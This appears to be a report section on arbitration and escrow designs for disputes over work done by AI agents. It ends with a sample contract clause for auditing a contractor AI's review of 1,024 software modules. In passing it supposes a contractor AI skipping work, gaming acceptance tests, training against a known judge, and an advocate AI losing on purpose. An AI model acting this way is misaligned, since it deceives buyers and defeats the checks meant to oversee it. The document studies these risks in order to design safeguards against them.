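The American Arbitration Association has gone furthest in putting AI into arbitration. Vos describes an AI arbitrator that the Association announced in December 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator tests the reasoning before issuing the award. Vos was unsure whether the limit was $25,000 or $50,000, but the value of the whole software contract would exceed either.

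No AI advocate attacks the draft, so this is not a debate. The reviewer is closer to the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment who heard from a single AI consultant. Those judges became more confident but not more accurate. A real reviewer has advantages they lacked, including the parties' own documents. The association could test whether reviewers catch more errors when a second AI system argues against the draft.

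For disputes between AI agents, the American Arbitration Association has so far proposed a framework, not a hearing procedure. The association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* summarises a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and David Fischer of Integra Ledger. They want every transaction to have verifiable answers to four questions: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they act, what the parties agreed, and how far the agent's authority extends. In the software dispute, the answers would identify the company that owes the refund and the applicable version of the contract, but they would not help decide whether the AI read module 617.

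### Escrow with one evaluator

Software can also hold and release the money. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for doing this on Ethereum. A job starts as *open*. It becomes *funded* when the client locks up the payment and *submitted* when the provider delivers the work. An *evaluator* chosen in advance then marks it completed or rejected. Only the evaluator can mark a job completed. If the job expires before the evaluator decides, the client gets the money back.

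The evaluator could be the client, a network of outside reporters or a program that checks a cryptographic proof. According to CryptoSlate, the proposal warns that a malicious evaluator can mark jobs complete or reject them arbitrarily. The proposal recommends reputation systems or deposits for larger jobs but includes no way to dispute the result.

The design causes two problems for the software review. First, a job ends in full payment or full refund, so a contract that deducts money for skipped modules would have to divide the review into several jobs. Second, the parties could make the evaluator a program that waits for a hearing and an appeal, but the buyer would automatically get a refund if the job expired before they finished. A buyer who expected to lose would then have a reason to delay, much as one side can win a fraud proof by making the other run out of time.

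There is a little real use. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread (2026) welcomed what they called the first production deployment they knew of, while their own evaluators were still running on a test network. In April 2026 another participant announced there that an automated evaluator on a test network had rejected its first job after giving the provider 58, a grade of D. The announcement contains no finding about the work itself, which a losing contractor would want to see.

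### Drafts that would add a dispute procedure

*RFC: Procedure Manifests*, a forum post that its author calls a sketch, would use a procedure that both sides sign in advance as the evaluator. The *manifest* fixes the requirements, the AI models that will judge, their exact instructions, the number of runs, the admissible evidence, the burden of proof and the remedy. Because the procedure is cheap to run, each side can try it privately before deciding whether to start a dispute.

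Replies to the post exposed a weakness in that plan. One user had run an AI judge as an acceptance test on a delivery contract. Even with the model and settings fixed, about 4 per cent of verdicts changed when the same case was run again. The changes came in borderline cases, which are the ones people dispute. If one case in ten were borderline, 40 per cent of those verdicts would have changed.

Another user showed that the first draft could produce opposite results from identical evidence. The manifest required a judge's confidence to reach 0.7 but had no rule for combining five runs. In the user's example, the runs gave confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. Their average is 0.81, which releases the money, but their median is 0.69, which refunds it.

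The September 2026 version drops confidence scores and treats any split among the judges as unresolved, so the party with the burden of proof loses. This is clearer, but it makes the burden much more important, because if three judges are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, they will split in 27 per cent of cases.

Publishing the exact judge in advance also lets a contractor AI practise against it. The manifest could instead list several acceptable models, and the escrow agent could draw one after the work arrives.

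Two other proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Both are individual submissions that expire on 8 March 2027, and neither is a standard.

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) makes liability a required term of contracts between AI agents. The seller posts a bond, a verifier judges the delivery, and a separate *facilitator* with no discretion moves the money. A delivery that lacks the required evidence counts as a failure. If the delivery passes, the seller receives the buyer's money, but the bond stays locked during a challenge window in which anyone may submit a fraud proof. In the draft's example, a job costs 180 dollars, the bond is 18 dollars and the window lasts an hour. The example assumes rerunning the work will detect any failure. An hour would be far too short for the buyer's advocate to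 search the record of a software review.

PACT also requires acceptance tests that a seller cannot pass by delivering almost nothing. A test that only required every reported flaw to be genuine would not meet this requirement, because a contractor AI could pass it by reporting one genuine flaw and stopping. The draft leaves the forum for disputes to others. Sharma presents the draft as an experiment that will succeed if two independent facilitators can settle contracts with it.

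*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) describes a forum for two kinds of dispute. A program can decide the first kind from the signed record, such as whether the AI opened 1,024 files. Arbitrators, who may be people or AI models, decide disputes that depend on what the parties agreed, such as whether the AI read the files carefully. Appeals go to a panel of five by default. An AI agent can flag a problem, but only the person or company it acts for can file a dispute, so the protocol does not need AI systems to have legal rights.

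The first version would cover only disputes between US businesses. Its arbitrators would come from a list kept by SwarmSync, the company Stone gives as his affiliation, which a losing party might question. Under the draft, silence counts as approval, so a buyer who misses the deadline loses the right to complain. Stone designed the draft's advance agreement to count as a written arbitration agreement under US law, but warns that whether it can be enforced will depend on the place and the facts.

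Kleros, unlike these drafts, has been deciding disputes since 2018. It draws human jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, and an appeal brings in a larger jury. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and those in the minority lose part of their deposit. This rewards jurors for predicting how the others will vote, which works well when the truth is easy to see. But a juror who spends three hours discovering that module 617 differs from module 212 at line 40 may lose money if the others spend five minutes and miss it. Stone cites a Kleros figure that about 40 per cent of decentralised arbitration cases depend on an ambiguous specification, which better logs or juries cannot fix afterwards.

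None of these systems is built around a debate between AI advocates. The easiest places to add one would be a procedure manifest, which already sets the judge, the evidence and the burden of proof, or ADRP's arbitration stage.

### A clause for the 1,024 modules

The clause below uses expert determination for skipped modules, with a short debate when the two sides disagree. The parties are the buyer and the company that operates the contractor AI. A human escrow agent holds the $100,000.

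| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Record.** The contractor AI reads the modules from a server that the escrow agent runs. The server logs each file opened, with times, and stores the AI's notes as it writes them. Both sides get the same access and search tools for ten days. | The contractor AI cannot rewrite the log, and neither side can win by withholding it. |
| **Payment.** After delivery, the escrow agent picks ten modules at random for an expert to examine. Each one found to be skipped reduces the price by 10,000 dollars. | Ten modules cost 1,500 dollars to examine, and the deduction grows with the share of the work skipped. |
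| **Advocates.** If the operator disputes a finding, each side gets a copy of the same AI model, from a developer with no link to either party. The copies share no memory and exchange only messages that the judge can read. Either side may add evidence that its advocate left out. | Equal models keep skill from deciding the case. The last sentence guards against an advocate that loses on purpose. |
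| **Length.** Each side states its position first, then makes up to ten claims of at most 150 words, each tied to a log entry or a line of code. Each side replies once, and the operator's side goes last. The judge may allow more if fairness requires it. | A flood of claims can persuade whether or not they are true. The judge's discretion answers the complaint that a side could not put its case. |
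| **Judge.** The escrow agent draws a human software expert from an agreed list once the dispute begins. The judge opens the cited entries and writes the reasons without AI help. Allegations of concealment go to a human arbitrator instead. | Nobody can train an advocate against a judge whose name they don't know. Concealment raises legal questions, such as whose knowledge counts, that a software expert is not trained to answer. |
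| **Burden.** A sampled module with no notes counts as skipped. Otherwise the buyer must show that a skip is more likely than not, and the judge must name the entry that proves it. | The contractor AI decides whether notes exist. Beyond that, an undecided judge should not take money from a contractor that is probably honest. |
| **Appeal.** The operator may ask for a second judge, who reads the submissions in reverse order and does not see the first ruling. A deduction stands only if both judges find a skip. The disputed sum stays in escrow until then. | A second opinion protects an honest contractor from one judge's mistake. |

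The parties should record that each $10,000 deduction is an estimate for the whole job, based on a sample of ten. Otherwise, a court might see the deduction as a penalty for one skipped module worth $98 and refuse to enforce it.

The parties should also test the judges on planted cases before signing. Suppose honest work costs the operator 60,000 dollars, so skipping three modules in ten saves 18,000. The expert should find about three skips in the sample, worth 30,000 dollars in deductions, but the operator can dispute and appeal every one. If the expert spots 99 per cent of skips and the two judges err independently, cheating becomes unprofitable only when each judge is right at least 78 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent if there were no appeal. Judges who rule on log entries may well reach 78 per cent, but the parties can use the test to check.
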